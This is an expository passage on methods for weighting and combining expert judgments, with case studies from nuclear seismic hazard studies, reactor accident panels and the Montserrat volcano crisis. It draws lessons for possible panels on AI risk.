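The optimised cutoff causes much of the instability, and an analyst can leave it out. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, some of them biased or overconfident, who answered 20 calibration questions and then 40 new ones. With the optimised cutoff, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the combination did little or no better than equal weights on the new questions. Without a cutoff, performance weights reduced the error score by roughly 14% to 19%. This score measures how accurate the percentiles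 are and differs from the one Cooke uses.

Calleo programmed his simulated experts to keep the same strengths and weaknesses on the new questions, so the simulation assumes that performance carries over. Without a cutoff, Cooke's proof that experts gain nothing by misstating their beliefs also no longer applies. Cooke acknowledged in 2008 that some practitioners set the cutoff low enough to give everyone some weight. He thought this was inconsistent with the theory but said it had worked well in practice.

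### The critics' case

In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued against performance weights in *Risk Analysis*, which also published several replies. One of their main objections was that experts answer too few questions. According to Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Bolger and Rowe held that ten questions are too few to show whether an expert is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Equal weights avoid this problem because the analyst has no weights to estimate.

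The objection is right about small differences. Ten questions are too few to distinguish an expert whose ranges contain the truth 90% of the time from one whose ranges contain it 80% of the time, but they are usually enough to distinguish experts as far apart as A and B, and gaps of that size are common on real panels. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi also found that real panels were easier to tell apart from their scrambled versions when they had more calibration questions.

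Cooke (2015) replied that Bolger and Rowe had ignored the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered that only experiments could settle the matter. Robert Winkler, another commentator, wrote that he usually cared more about informative distributions than about well-calibrated ones. That preference favors performance weights, which trade calibration for informativeness. Winkler and colleagues later warned that experts' scores might depend on which calibration questions were chosen, as happened with the ice-sheet panel.

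*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) uses data from a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Participants gave probabilities for political, economic and military events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. Hanea and colleagues put the best performers from one year into a single group the next year without telling them why. That group did better than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the one year with enough data, they also applied Cooke's weights within the group. This improved the group's score slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant either, and it was measured in-sample, on the same questions used to set the weights.

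Hanea and colleagues support performance weights, but they agree with Bolger and Rowe that discussion among experts helps. Most participants who changed their estimates after a discussion moved towards what actually happened. No comparison group revised its estimates without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from answering twice. Discussion has a practical advantage over weights because it needs no calibration questions.

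Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, applied the Classical Model to predictions of 13 monitoring results for the Great Barrier Reef, made by 58 experts in eight groups. Performance weights gave narrower ranges than equal weights but no real gain in accuracy. With the optimised cutoff, some groups' best estimates were worse than those of the middle-ranked individual. This test was also in-sample, so if anything it should have favoured performance weights. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can help, but that this can't be guaranteed in advance.

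Another objection to performance weights is the work they require. Hemming and colleagues found it hard to write questions whose answers would arrive within three to six months, even about one of the most closely monitored ecosystems in the world. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi say the main obstacles are the time it takes to measure performance and the shortage of analysts who understand the statistics. On the ice-sheet panel, agreeing on the best set of calibration questions took longer than writing them.

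Much of the supporting evidence also comes from people associated with the method. Cooke co-wrote the two largest recent tests, and Thomas Mazzuchi, his co-author on the latest, also worked on the Eggstaff study. Hanea and colleagues note that most of the methods for validating expert judgment come from advocates of the Classical Model. These ties call for caution, but the data are public, and Colson and Cooke checked their program against the standard software, which they say nobody had done for the rival programs. Tests by outsiders generally show smaller gains, but those tests are either smaller or, if they hid one question at a time, biased against performance weights.

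Two papers may help explain why the results differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to a panel of language models instead of people. Equal weights were competitive when all the models were strong but did badly once unreliable models joined. Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance, though they were not best on every measure. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), which concerns surveys of professional inflation forecasts, treats the simple average as a benchmark that is hard to beat. Performance weights probably help most when a panel mixes good judges with very bad ones, and organisers of a panel on AI risk cannot know whether theirs does until they test its members.

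### From calibration questions to target questions

More basically, all the out-of-sample tests show only that experts who do well on some calibration questions tend to do well on others that the same analyst chose for the same panel. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi acknowledge that the results might not extend to the target questions if experts' scores depend on circumstances peculiar to the calibration questions. Their scrambling test uses the same answers, so it cannot rule this out.

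Some indirect evidence suggests that performance carries over from one set of questions to another. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution outscored their students on technical questions, in both calibration and information, so the scores reflect knowledge of a field. The tournament groups suggest that good forecasters in one year remain good in the next, at least on similar questions. Neither result shows how similar the questions must be for performance to carry over. Hemming and colleagues list this as an open problem and point out that fields often have vague boundaries, which makes the relevance of a question a matter of judgment.

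Only forecasting records from AI itself can show how far skill on one kind of AI question carries over to another.

### Weighting by reputation

Testing experts is expensive, while weighting them by reputation would cost almost nothing. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, tried reputation weights on seven panels from the joint European and US studies of reactor accidents. They weighted each expert by how many papers by other panel members cited that expert's work. They excluded self-citations, which in most cases outnumbered the rest.

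Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang found that citation weights beat equal weights on four of the seven panels. Performance weights beat citation weights on all seven, but that comparison was unfair because the performance weights had been fitted to the same questions. A more worrying result came from the panel on early health effects of radiation, where citation weights had an accuracy score of 0.002, against 0.09 for equal weights. One member of that panel had no citations from the others. When the researchers removed this person, the accuracy of the performance-weighted combination fell from 0.39 to 0.02. An organiser who used citations to decide whom to invite would have left that expert out. Citation counts also favour older scientists, who have had more time to publish.

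Experts' opinions of one another don't seem to be a good guide to accuracy either, although the evidence is thin. Knowledge (XXG), an unofficial copy of Wikipedia, mentions a few studies in which the experts whom colleagues ranked higher tended to perform worse. Hemming and colleagues found that some individuals on the Great Barrier Reef panel did better than their group's combined estimate, but that years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings would not have identified them. They advise organisers who lack the resources for calibration questions to use equal weights rather than rely on the expert with the best credentials.

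## Outlier experts and balanced panels in nuclear safety

In the 1980s two groups of specialists estimated the earthquake danger at the same American nuclear power plants and got very different answers. Neither group weighted its experts by their performance on calibration questions. A single expert turned out to account for much of the difference, and there was no agreed way to decide how much weight he should get. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its partners then spent several years developing a procedure for such cases. In the 1990s the NRC and the European Commission used a simpler method on another problem, drawing their panels equally from the United States and Europe and giving every expert the same weight.

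### Two estimates for the same power plants

In 1982 the US Geological Survey suggested in a letter that the NRC assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the East Coast. One had struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, and the Survey had begun to reconsider whether another could strike there or elsewhere on the coast. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a government laboratory in California, to study all 69 sites with operating plants east of the Rocky Mountains. It also recommended that the industry do its own study, so a group of utilities paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, to study 56 of the sites.

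Both used *probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, which estimates how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given level in a given period. Seismicity experts draw zones on a map and estimate how often earthquakes of each size occur in each zone. Ground-motion experts estimate how hard the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. A computer combines these estimates into a *hazard curve*, which shows the yearly probability that shaking will exceed each level. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that experts can read the same records and honestly disagree about both inputs.

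LLNL questioned 11 seismicity experts and five ground-motion experts individually and ran the calculation for every pairing. EPRI put its seismicity experts into six teams and left ground motion to its own analysts, who weighted three models.

The two studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but LLNL's estimates were consistently higher, and the mean curves differed far more than the medians. The National Research Council, which later reviewed the case, points out that when estimates span several orders of magnitude, the largest ones dominate their average. If four experts put the yearly probability of some level of shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert contributes 96% of it.

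### How the questions widened the gap

LLNL's first explanation, in 1987, was that the two studies had started counting earthquakes at different minimum sizes and used different ground-motion models, and that only LLNL had corrected for local soil and rock. The National Research Council observes that this explained the different answers but not why competent analysts had ended up with such different inputs. LLNL later traced the inputs to how it had questioned its experts.

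Seismologists usually describe a zone with the formula log N = a − b·m, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m, and a and b are constants for the zone. LLNL had sent its experts questionnaires asking for a and b and the uncertainty in each. But the constants are linked, because if the records establish how often small earthquakes happen, a higher b requires a higher a.

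Suppose the records show one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every four years, and an expert thinks that b lies between 0.8 and 1.0. To fit the records, a must rise from 2.6 to 3.4 as b rises, which gives a magnitude 7 earthquake every 1,000 to 4,000 years. If the computer instead treats the two ranges as independent, it can combine the highest a with the lowest b, which gives one every 160 years, or the lowest a with the highest b, which gives one every 25,000 years. No seismologist would accept the 160-year combination, because it also implies more than six times as many magnitude 4 earthquakes as the records show, but the average included it.

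A 1994 NRC report by Sobel, *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, describes the repair. In 1992 LLNL began interviewing the same experts in person, after sending them curves based on the previous 30 to 40 years of instrument readings and some 300 years of historical records. It asked them for earthquake rates at two magnitudes, 3.75 and a higher one near the top of each zone's range, and checked the answers against past earthquakes. The ground-motion experts met to discuss recent research, and then each estimated the shaking for specific cases, such as a magnitude 5 earthquake 10 kilometres away.

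The mean hazard fell by a factor of 5 to 30 at a ground acceleration of 0.2g, a fifth of gravitational acceleration. The new seismicity answers alone cut it about fivefold. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty was much smaller once they could express it in terms they could check. The new ground-motion answers cut the mean by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site.

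The regulator's figures had moved towards those of an industry that wanted low ones, which may make a sceptic suspicious. Sobel reports that closing the gap was not an aim of the work, and LLNL had checked the new answers against earthquake records, which counts in their favour. According to the National Research Council, the gap shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors, which it considered satisfactory given the remaining uncertainty.

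No weighting scheme could have fixed the original answers, because all the seismicity experts had answered the same badly framed question. A panel on AI risk could make the same mistake. If it asked its members separately for a capability's present level and its yearly growth, and then combined the extremes, it could produce forecasts that none of them believed.

### The fifth ground-motion expert

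The other part of the trouble was ground-motion expert 5, as LLNL's documents call him, whose model raised the hazard well above what the other four models implied. The US Department of Energy, which has nuclear sites of its own, had to decide whether to use his estimates when it set a standard for earthquake design, DOE (1992). The standard gives the ratio of LLNL's median hazard curves to EPRI's at 0.2g, with and without him, where a ratio of 1 means that the two studies agree.

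| LLNL hazard divided by EPRI hazard | With expert 5 | Without expert 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All sites, median ratio | 1.67 | 1.06 |
| All sites, mean ratio | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| Sites on soil, median ratio | 1.68 | 1.24 |
| Sites on soil, mean ratio | 3.59 | 2.30 |

At the typical site, LLNL's median estimate was two thirds higher than EPRI's with expert 5 and only 6% higher without him. His influence was large even though an outlier moves a median curve much less than a mean curve. He doesn't explain the whole gap, because the mean ratio was still 1.69 without him, which suggests that the studies remained far apart at some sites.

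DOE left expert 5 out of one draft of the standard and put him back in the next. A reviewer of that second version told DOE that his estimates made the LLNL mean an outlier and raised the design acceleration by about 25% to 40%. In the final version, DOE instructed its sites that had both studies to use LLNL's median curves without expert 5, together with EPRI's. His weight therefore went from zero to one fifth and back to zero, and each time the people choosing it could see how it affected the design acceleration.

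The department had better reasons than that history suggests. By then it had preliminary results from LLNL's second round for one of its sites, Savannah River in South Carolina, and the old estimates matched them better without expert 5 than with him. Expert 5 had also changed his model since the first round. But the comparison covered only one site, and the new results were partly based on his changed model, so they could hardly have agreed with his old one.

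The department's working group also concluded that neither study's mean curve should be used on its own, because LLNL's mean was sensitive to the highest estimates. In effect, the group had chosen medians over means as well as four experts over five. Both choices reduced the influence of high estimates, and people living near a plant might reasonably have asked why the group made them.

### A committee on procedure

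In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The sponsors first wanted it to reconcile the two studies. Once LLNL had found the main cause of their disagreement, the committee turned to writing guidance for future studies, published as *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). The committee's main conclusion was that differences between studies came more from their procedures than from their earth science.

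The committee interviewed people from both projects and found several faults. Responsibility for the results was spread over so many experts, analysts and sponsors that nobody clearly held it. Experts had not spent enough time arguing with each other face to face, and some complained that the way analysts combined their judgments was a "black box". Analysts had often chosen equal weights before they knew whether these made sense. They had also handled outliers awkwardly or not at all, and the committee says this problem was a primary motivation for its work.

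The committee's first remedy was to separate the roles an expert may play. A *proponent* argues for one model. An *evaluator* judges how well the data support each credible model. An *integrator* estimates how opinion is distributed across the whole informed scientific community. Panel members act as evaluators and then as integrators, and they act as proponents only when someone asks them to explain a particular model. The committee thought past studies had confused these roles, so analysts might mistake an expert's defence of a favourite theory for a balanced assessment.

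For the most contentious questions, the committee wanted a *technical facilitator/integrator*, usually a team of two or three people who together know the science, hazard analysis and expert elicitation. The integrator runs the meetings, interviews each expert, combines the results and defends them to regulators and outside reviewers. Budnitz and colleagues say that the integrator "owns" the study, but the experts remain responsible for their own interpretations, so an outsider knows whom to ask about each part. An integrator with this much power could easily start judging the other experts, and the committee insists that the role is not that of a "super-expert" who decides which scientist is right.

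The committee reserved this arrangement for the highest of four levels of study. At the lowest level one analyst reviews the literature, at the next the analyst also talks to researchers, and at the third the analyst brings them together to debate. Every level includes peer review. For the top level the committee recommends reviewers who follow the study from the beginning, because reviewers who arrive late can discover a faulty procedure only when it is too expensive to repeat. The committee admits that reviewers who follow the study throughout may lose some of their independence.

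### Four things to agree on

People who ask for consensus rarely say what they want the experts to agree about. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four possibilities, which would look like this on a panel asked about losses from AI-aided fraud:

1. Every expert believes the same figure or the same model, for example that losses will be $20 billion.
2. Every expert gives the same probability distribution for the losses.
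3. The experts hold different views, but agree that one combined distribution represents the panel.
4. The experts agree that one combined distribution represents the whole informed community, including people who are not on the panel.

The committee aims for the fourth. It expects agreement on the first two to be rare where the science is uncertain and warns against forcing agreement, since a false consensus hides uncertainty. Scientists who disagree about an earthquake model can much more easily agree on how many of their colleagues favour it.

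The committee tried this out at workshops on ground motion. The participants still differed over which model they would choose if they could use only one, but when the organisers asked them to distribute weights over all the models, their answers were very similar. Part of the earlier disagreement had come from misunderstandings about definitions and data. One participant said at the end, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees." That is encouraging, but the workshops could not show that the agreed weights were correct, since intensive discussion can also make experts agree because they have read the same papers and heard the same arguments.

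The interviews at the top level follow the same logic. Experts first give their own best estimate and their uncertainty about it. They then estimate what the community as a whole would say if all its members had the same information and had gone through the same discussions. An expert's own estimate may well be lower than the one they give for the community, and they can defend both.

### When equal weights are justified

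The committee wants equal weights to be the usual result because the integrator then does not have to tell a regulator which expert is best. But it objects to adopting them automatically. It thinks the analyst must first meet three conditions, which the procedure is largely designed to bring about.

The experts must depend on one another to the same degree. Seismologists share data and training, which makes complete independence nearly impossible, so the integrator gives every expert all the data and models. The experts must also be equally credible, which the integrator tries to ensure by selecting them carefully. Because the panel represents a whole community, it must be an unbiased sample of it.

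The last condition can fail even on a good panel. Suppose one of five experts backs a single model and refuses to consider any other. Budnitz and colleagues imagine adding four more experts, each of whom shares the view of a different one of the other four members. In this community of nine, the outlier's position deserves one ninth of the weight, and the other four positions deserve two ninths each. Equal weights on the original panel would have given the outlier one fifth, nearly twice the proper share.

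The committee would rather prevent that situation than correct for it, so it recommends written rules for choosing and removing members. It reproduces the rules from a study of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the government planned to store nuclear waste. Those rules allowed the removal of a member who promoted one theory to the exclusion of all others, repeatedly arrived unprepared or was hostile to colleagues, but not of a member simply for having an unusual estimate. This protection is sensible, but an expert with an unusual estimate is often stubborn too, and the integrator decides which description applies.

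If equal weights still don't fit, the integrator may assign unequal ones. In rare cases the integrator may abandon numerical weights and draw the combined distribution by judgment, which Budnitz and colleagues call "weighing" rather than "weighting". They give the example of two experts who disagree about whether a piece of evidence is relevant. The integrator concludes the evidence is probably irrelevant to very low values but matters for moderate ones, and draws a curve that follows one expert at the low end and moves towards the other for moderate values. The integrator shows it to both experts, considers their replies and publishes everyone's curves with the reasons. This method uses the experts' arguments, which an average ignores, but two competent integrators could draw different curves from the same interviews.

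### One fifth or one hundredth

The committee defines an *outlier expert* as one whose interpretation is far from the rest of the panel's and who cannot support it with data or reasoning that persuades the integrator and the other members. It gives the example of an expert in a past hazard study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would occur throughout a large region of the United States.

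An outlier on a panel of five makes up one fifth of it. The organisers had judged everyone equally qualified beforehand, so cutting the outlier's weight afterwards looks like replacing the expert's judgment with the integrator's. Budnitz and colleagues call this a logical trap, and they escape it by treating the panel as a sample of the wider expert community. If the integrator asks who else shares the view, even the outlier may admit to being the only one among a hundred specialists. The panel has then drawn one very rare opinion, and its proper weight is 1/100. The journal version, *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), compares the panel to a stratified sample, in which a pollster deliberately includes small groups and then scales their answers down to the groups' true size.

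The effect on the earlier example is large:

| Weight of the expert who says 1 in 1,000 | Mean yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 1/5 | About 1 in 4,800 |
| 1/9 | About 1 in 8,300 |
| 1/100 | About 1 in 50,000 |

The argument is sound if the aim is a census, but it depends entirely on the figure of one hundred. In the committee's example, that figure comes from the outlier and the other panellists, who might misjudge how many colleagues agree with them. A survey of the field would be a better source, and on AI risk its result could easily differ from a panel's guess.

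A single specialist out of a hundred may also have noticed something the others missed, and a rule based on head counts gives that person almost no influence until the others agree. The requirement that an outlier must also have failed to persuade the panel gives some protection, but the panelists who disagree with the outlier judge whether the reasons are persuasive. A test against known answers would let the outlier prevail without their approval, but nothing in the committee's procedure does this.

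The committee also advises the integrator not to reduce an expert's weight if doing so would barely change the result, and it notes that a lower-than-average estimate usually has little effect on the mean. If the fifth expert in the example had said 1 in 10 million, the mean would be about 1 in 125,000, and cutting that expert's weight to 1/100 would move it only to about 1 in 101,000. An integrator would sensibly leave the weight alone. As a result, only experts with alarming estimates have to defend themselves. On a panel about catastrophic AI risk, the members who worry most would quickly notice this, and they would be right to object unless the integrator questioned both ends of the range equally hard.

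In a foreword to the 1997 report, the sponsors wrote that reducing an outlier's weight was better than keeping strictly to equal weights, which could let one outlier drive the final result. All three sponsors ran, regulated or did research for nuclear plants. That does not make them wrong about the statistics, but a similar statement by AI companies about experts who predict disaster would persuade few people outside the industry.

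### What reviewers and later users made of it

The National Research Council liked the idea of an integrator and the separation of proponents from evaluators, but in its conclusions it doubted that experts can assess what the whole informed community thinks on every relevant question. This is a central problem for the method because both the fourth kind of consensus and the weight of 1/100 rely on that ability, which is hard to test without surveying the community.

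It also considered the full procedure so costly that only operators of major critical facilities would use it, and it regarded the committee's formulas for combining judgments as examples, since an integrator's judgment might be at least as valid. It had asked the committee to document how it drew its lessons from earlier studies, but reported that the requested details were missing, so readers cannot check some of the diagnosis.

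Regulators adopted the procedure anyway. American rules require applicants to address the uncertainty in their earthquake estimates, and according to NRC guidance written 15 years after the committee's report, the report had provided the framework for many hazard studies. This is good evidence that regulators and experts find the procedure workable. It doesn't show that the hazard estimates are accurate, because the earthquakes in question are so rare that a plant may run for its whole life without one that would test the estimates.

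The Swiss nuclear operators used the most demanding level of the committee's procedure for PEGASOS, a study of their plant sites completed in 2004. The results were higher than some in the industry thought credible, and Jens-Uwe Klügel, an engineer at the Gösgen plant, published a critique the following year. Critics have scored the PEGASOS experts after the fact, which is a weaker test than Cooke's method intends. The experts had not agreed to the questions or to the consequences of a bad score, and anyone who picks the questions after reading the answers can unintentionally favour one side. The procedure also asks experts to describe the spread of opinion in their field, so a range that looks too wide may accurately reflect disagreement among experts.

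That leaves a panel's sponsors in a bad position if they dislike the result, because they have already accepted the procedure and have no test agreed in advance to appeal to. If the operators had included calibration questions in the original interviews, everyone would have known before the dispute whether the experts' ranges were too wide.

### Reactor accidents and two sets of weights

The NRC used large expert panels before the seismic committee existed. For NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents at five American plants, it asked experts to estimate quantities such as the pressure that would build up inside a reactor's containment building. Budnitz and colleagues report that the study's method required equal weights. If two experts gave different distributions, the analysts took the point halfway between them at every value, and the experts' reasons played no role in the calculation.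 The raw judgments were still useful to people who disagreed with the averaging. Other researchers later took three experts' estimates of the pressure rise at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee and recombined them under various assumptions about how far the experts depended on each other and shared the same bias.

The European Commission and the NRC built on this experience in the 1990s, when they jointly studied the consequences of a reactor accident. Each had its own computer model of how radioactive material spreads, settles on the ground, enters food and harms people, and both needed uncertainty ranges for the inputs. They created a panel for each subject, with equal numbers of experts from Europe and the United States, and gave every expert the same weight. This was political consensus in the sense described earlier.

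With equal numbers of European and American experts, all weighted equally, each side supplied half of every result, so neither could complain that the other's scientists had set the figures for its regulators. Performance weights often give all the weight to one expert, so one side's scientist would quite likely have set the figures for both.

The analysts still asked the experts calibration questions and calculated performance weights, so readers can see what was lost through the agreement. Two of the panels show how much that loss can vary.

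For the panel on early health effects of radiation, where citation weights performed badly, equal weights and performance weights both had acceptable accuracy scores (0.09 and 0.39), and the higher score depended on a single member. The partners lost little by weighting everyone equally on this subject.

The panel on how radioactive particles settle on the ground was the only one whose equal-weight combination gave medians below nearly all the true values. The panel as a whole was biased towards low values, and balancing Europeans against Americans could not remove a bias that both groups shared.

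Under Cooke and Goossens's standard for accepting equal weights, the partners had good grounds for using them on health effects but poor grounds on settling particles. They could know this only because they had asked the calibration questions, so the questions are worth asking even for a body that never intends to use performance weights.

An international panel on AI could copy this arrangement. Countries could nominate equal numbers of experts and agree to weight them equally, and analysts could still score each expert and publish both the equal-weight and performance-weighted results. If the two were close, nobody would need to argue about weights. If they differed widely, or if the equal-weight combination failed on the calibration questions, readers would learn that the political agreement had made the panel's results less reliable.

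Publishing two results also lets people pick the one that suits them. In the earlier example of the 10% rule, equal weights gave about 15% and another set of weights gave about 4%, so a company that opposes the rule would quote 4% and a campaigner would quote 15%. The Department of Energy's drafts show that officials face the same temptation when they can see how each choice affects a plant's design. The partners in the accident study avoided the problem by basing the official result on equal weights and using the performance weights as a check. An AI panel that reports both results would have to say before the interviews which one governs, and what score on the calibration questions would make it switch to the other.

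## Performance weights in the Montserrat volcano crisis

The partners in the reactor accident studies calculated performance weights but based their official result on equal ones. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, scientists used performance weights to advise officials during an eruption that began in 1995 and threatened people's homes. Cooke and colleagues call the Classical Model a key procedure for supporting decisions there until 2018. Studies of volcanoes and dams also make up much of the method's record, with 231 of the 521 experts and 43% of the judgments in Cooke and Goossens's collection.

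### An eruption on a small island

The Soufrière Hills volcano occupies about a third of the island of Montserrat, a British overseas territory. It had been quiet for some 400 years when it began to blast out steam in July 1995. The greatest danger came from pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill nearly everyone they reach. A flow could start with an explosion or with the collapse of the lava dome, a mound of thick lava that builds up over the vent. Wadge, Voight and colleagues, in *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, count five phases of dome growth between November 1995 and February 2010.

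Officials had to decide whom to evacuate, where to draw the exclusion zone and when people could return. The British government was responsible for the risk, and local authorities moved the zone's boundaries as the danger shifted. In June 1997 a volcanic flow killed 19 people inside the zone. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) reports that the eruption destroyed the capital, Plymouth, and that the population fell from about 12,000 to just over 4,000. Caution was also expensive. Evacuations emptied about 60% of the island, and *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009) puts the economic losses at more than $1 billion by 2001.

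In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe, a French island near Montserrat, evacuated a large population for several months, but the expected eruption never came. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, recalls that the scientists there quarrelled in public with one another, journalists and politicians, and that volcanology lost credibility. In 1994 he and a colleague, Gordon Woo, suggested using the Classical Model in the next crisis, and Montserrat's volcano became active a year later. In an article quoted by the climate scientist Judith Curry (2015), Aspinall says that the British government asked him, as an independent volcanologist, to help reconcile the scientists' differing views.

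Aspinall proposed the method, applied it, and wrote or co-wrote the fullest accounts of how it went. They are detailed and fairly frank about the difficulties, but they call for the same caution as Cooke's tests of his own model.

### Calibration questions written in a hurry

The team drew up a small set of calibration questions in the first weeks of the crisis. One asked what percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide, and another asked for the published cost of a well-known evacuation. Aspinall says the questions tested how people reasoned about volcanic hazards, not how much volcanology they knew.

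These questions fall in the middle of Hanea and Nane's ranking. The first was about a past fact in volcanology, the second was closer to economics, and neither was about Soufrière Hills. Aspinall concedes that scoring experts is harder to justify in volcanology than in a field such as meteorology, where forecasters find out every day whether they were right.

More than 70 scientists and technical staff worked at the Montserrat Volcano Observatory in the first decade, and nearly all answered the questions and received a score. Because everyone answered the same questions, the analysts could compare a newcomer with someone who had arrived in 1995. But a newcomer who had heard the answers from a colleague could have earned a high weight, and Aspinall does not say how the team guarded against this.

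The scientists made their first forecasts in August and September 1995 and updated them in March and August 1996. They filled in an *event tree*, a diagram in which each branch represents something the volcano might do next and has a probability. Early branches separated an eruption beginning with a dome from one beginning with an explosion. Later branches separated flows staying in the Tar River valley from flows running north or west.

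### Making the weights tolerable

When the analysts counted every calibration question, the highest-scoring expert had 48,000 times the weight of the lowest. The people who commissioned the work doubted that the questions justified such differences, as clients of the Classical Model often do.

Aspinall responded by turning off the optimised cutoff, which would have left many people with no weight. He also tested the effect of scoring people as if they had answered fewer questions, which Hanea and Nane advise against. Counting half as many questions reduced the ratio from 48,000 to 174, and counting a third as many reduced it to 27. Aspinall writes that scores compressed like this are often "more tolerable to the stakeholders".

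Experts A and B from the earlier example show how much the setting can matter. Suppose A puts the chance of a large dome collapse in the next year at 5% and B puts it at 50%. Suppose also that a collapse has a 2% chance of sending a flow into a certain village and killing everyone there.

| How many calibration questions count | Highest weight divided by lowest on Montserrat | A and B's combined probability of a collapse | A villager's risk of death in a year |
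|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,000 | 5.2% | About 1 in 960 |
| Half | 174 | 9.9% | About 1 in 500 |
| A third | 27 | 17% | About 1 in 290 |
| None (equal weights) | 1 | 27.5% | About 1 in 180 |

The villager's estimated risk varies fivefold with the setting, although neither expert has changed an answer. Aspinall calls the setting a modelling parameter that the analyst can and should choose, but he doesn't say which setting was used for each forecast on Montserrat.

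He defends the compression by reporting that the combined distribution kept almost the same accuracy score under all three settings. It became less informative because the low scorers' extreme values widened its ranges, and he regards these wider ranges as a conservative picture of how uncertain the group really was. The result got worse by the Classical Model's own measure, but the team gained a set of weights that people would accept.

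Clients had an even larger say in a British study of erosion inside dams, which Aspinall describes alongside Montserrat. The study's owners first limited the highest weight to 100 times the lowest, then agreed to drop some of the 11 experts, provided that at least six kept some weight. On one question the combined median was 987 under one arrangement and 1,470 under the other. That difference was small compared with the uncertainty, as the ranges ran from below 100 to above 20,000.

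### From probabilities to the odds of dying

After the deaths in 1997, a Risk Assessment Panel turned the scientists' forecasts into full risk assessments. In 2003, a Scientific Advisory Committee appointed by the British government replaced the panel. The committee usually met every six months.

At a typical meeting, the members looked at the observatory's latest data and then judged how likely each of 10 to 30 scenarios was over the following 12 months, such as an explosion, a large dome collapse or a sideways blast. The Classical Model combined their answers into a probability for each scenario, with a range around it. A Monte Carlo simulation then ran the coming year many times, drawing at random which events occurred and how severe they were. For each run, it estimated the number of deaths using models of how far flows travel and census figures on where people lived.

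The committee estimated the probability of ten or more deaths in a year as the share of simulated years with at least ten deaths. Repeating this for other death tolls produced a curve of the risk to the whole island. The committee also calculated the yearly risk of death for one person living in each zone and stated it as odds, such as 1 in 1,000.

The ranges around the probabilities let analysts use the Classical Model's usual three-value format for yes-or-no events. An expert can say that the chance of a collapse is probably 10% but could be anywhere from 2% to 30%. Analysts can then apply weights that experts earned on measurable quantities to an event that will happen once or not at all. But nobody can check the range afterwards, because the outcome wouldn't show whether the right figure was 10%, whether or not the dome collapsed. An AI panel could give the same kind of ranges for a catastrophe,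 but nobody could check those either.

### What officials did with the figures

In a preliminary statement, the committee generally said whether the risk in the populated area had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Within a few weeks it published a summary of four or five pages and a long report with the full technical analysis. Members kept the method the same from 1997 on, so that a change in the figures would reflect a change in the volcano, not in the calculation.

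The authorities particularly liked a chart that ranked the yearly risk of death from the volcano alongside the risks of everyday hazards and jobs. Other charts compared the volcano with hurricanes and earthquakes, or showed how much the risk would fall if officials moved the boundary of the exclusion zone farther out. The exclusion-zone charts were probably the most useful advice in the crisis, because they estimated the effect of a choice that officials had.

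Numerical forecasts have some advantage over verbal ones. Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked people whether they would evacuate an imaginary town based on an eruption forecast. Fewer chose to evacuate when the forecast used a verbal term than when it used the equivalent number, and the gap was larger among scientists. But many participants also misunderstood how a probability depends on the period it covers. On Montserrat, some forecasts covered six months and others a year. If the danger stays constant, a 10% chance over six months is a 19% chance over a year, so an official who mistook the six-month figure for a yearly one could underestimate the yearly risk by almost half.

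Officials on Montserrat had no agreed level of risk at which they had to act. Changing the weights could therefore only move a figure that they considered along with everything else, whereas in the example of the 10% rule it could switch a safety requirement on or off. Even a fivefold difference between weighting schemes might not have changed a decision. This made it less urgent to get the weights right, but outsiders could not tell what effect the weights had.

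Officials were much less open about their decisions than the scientists were about how they reached their figures. Aspinall and Wadge say that the authorities did not formally explain to the committee why they moved a boundary, and that few if any of these decisions can be traced to a particular piece of its advice. Most were consistent with the risk levels the committee had reported. The observatory had more direct influence, since it gave day-to-day guidance and recommended changes in the official hazard level.

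### Whether the forecasts were any good

Aspinall and Wadge checked 110 of the committee's probabilities against what the volcano did. They used the *Brier score*, which squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event did not happen, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A forecast has positive "skill" if it scores better than a baseline.

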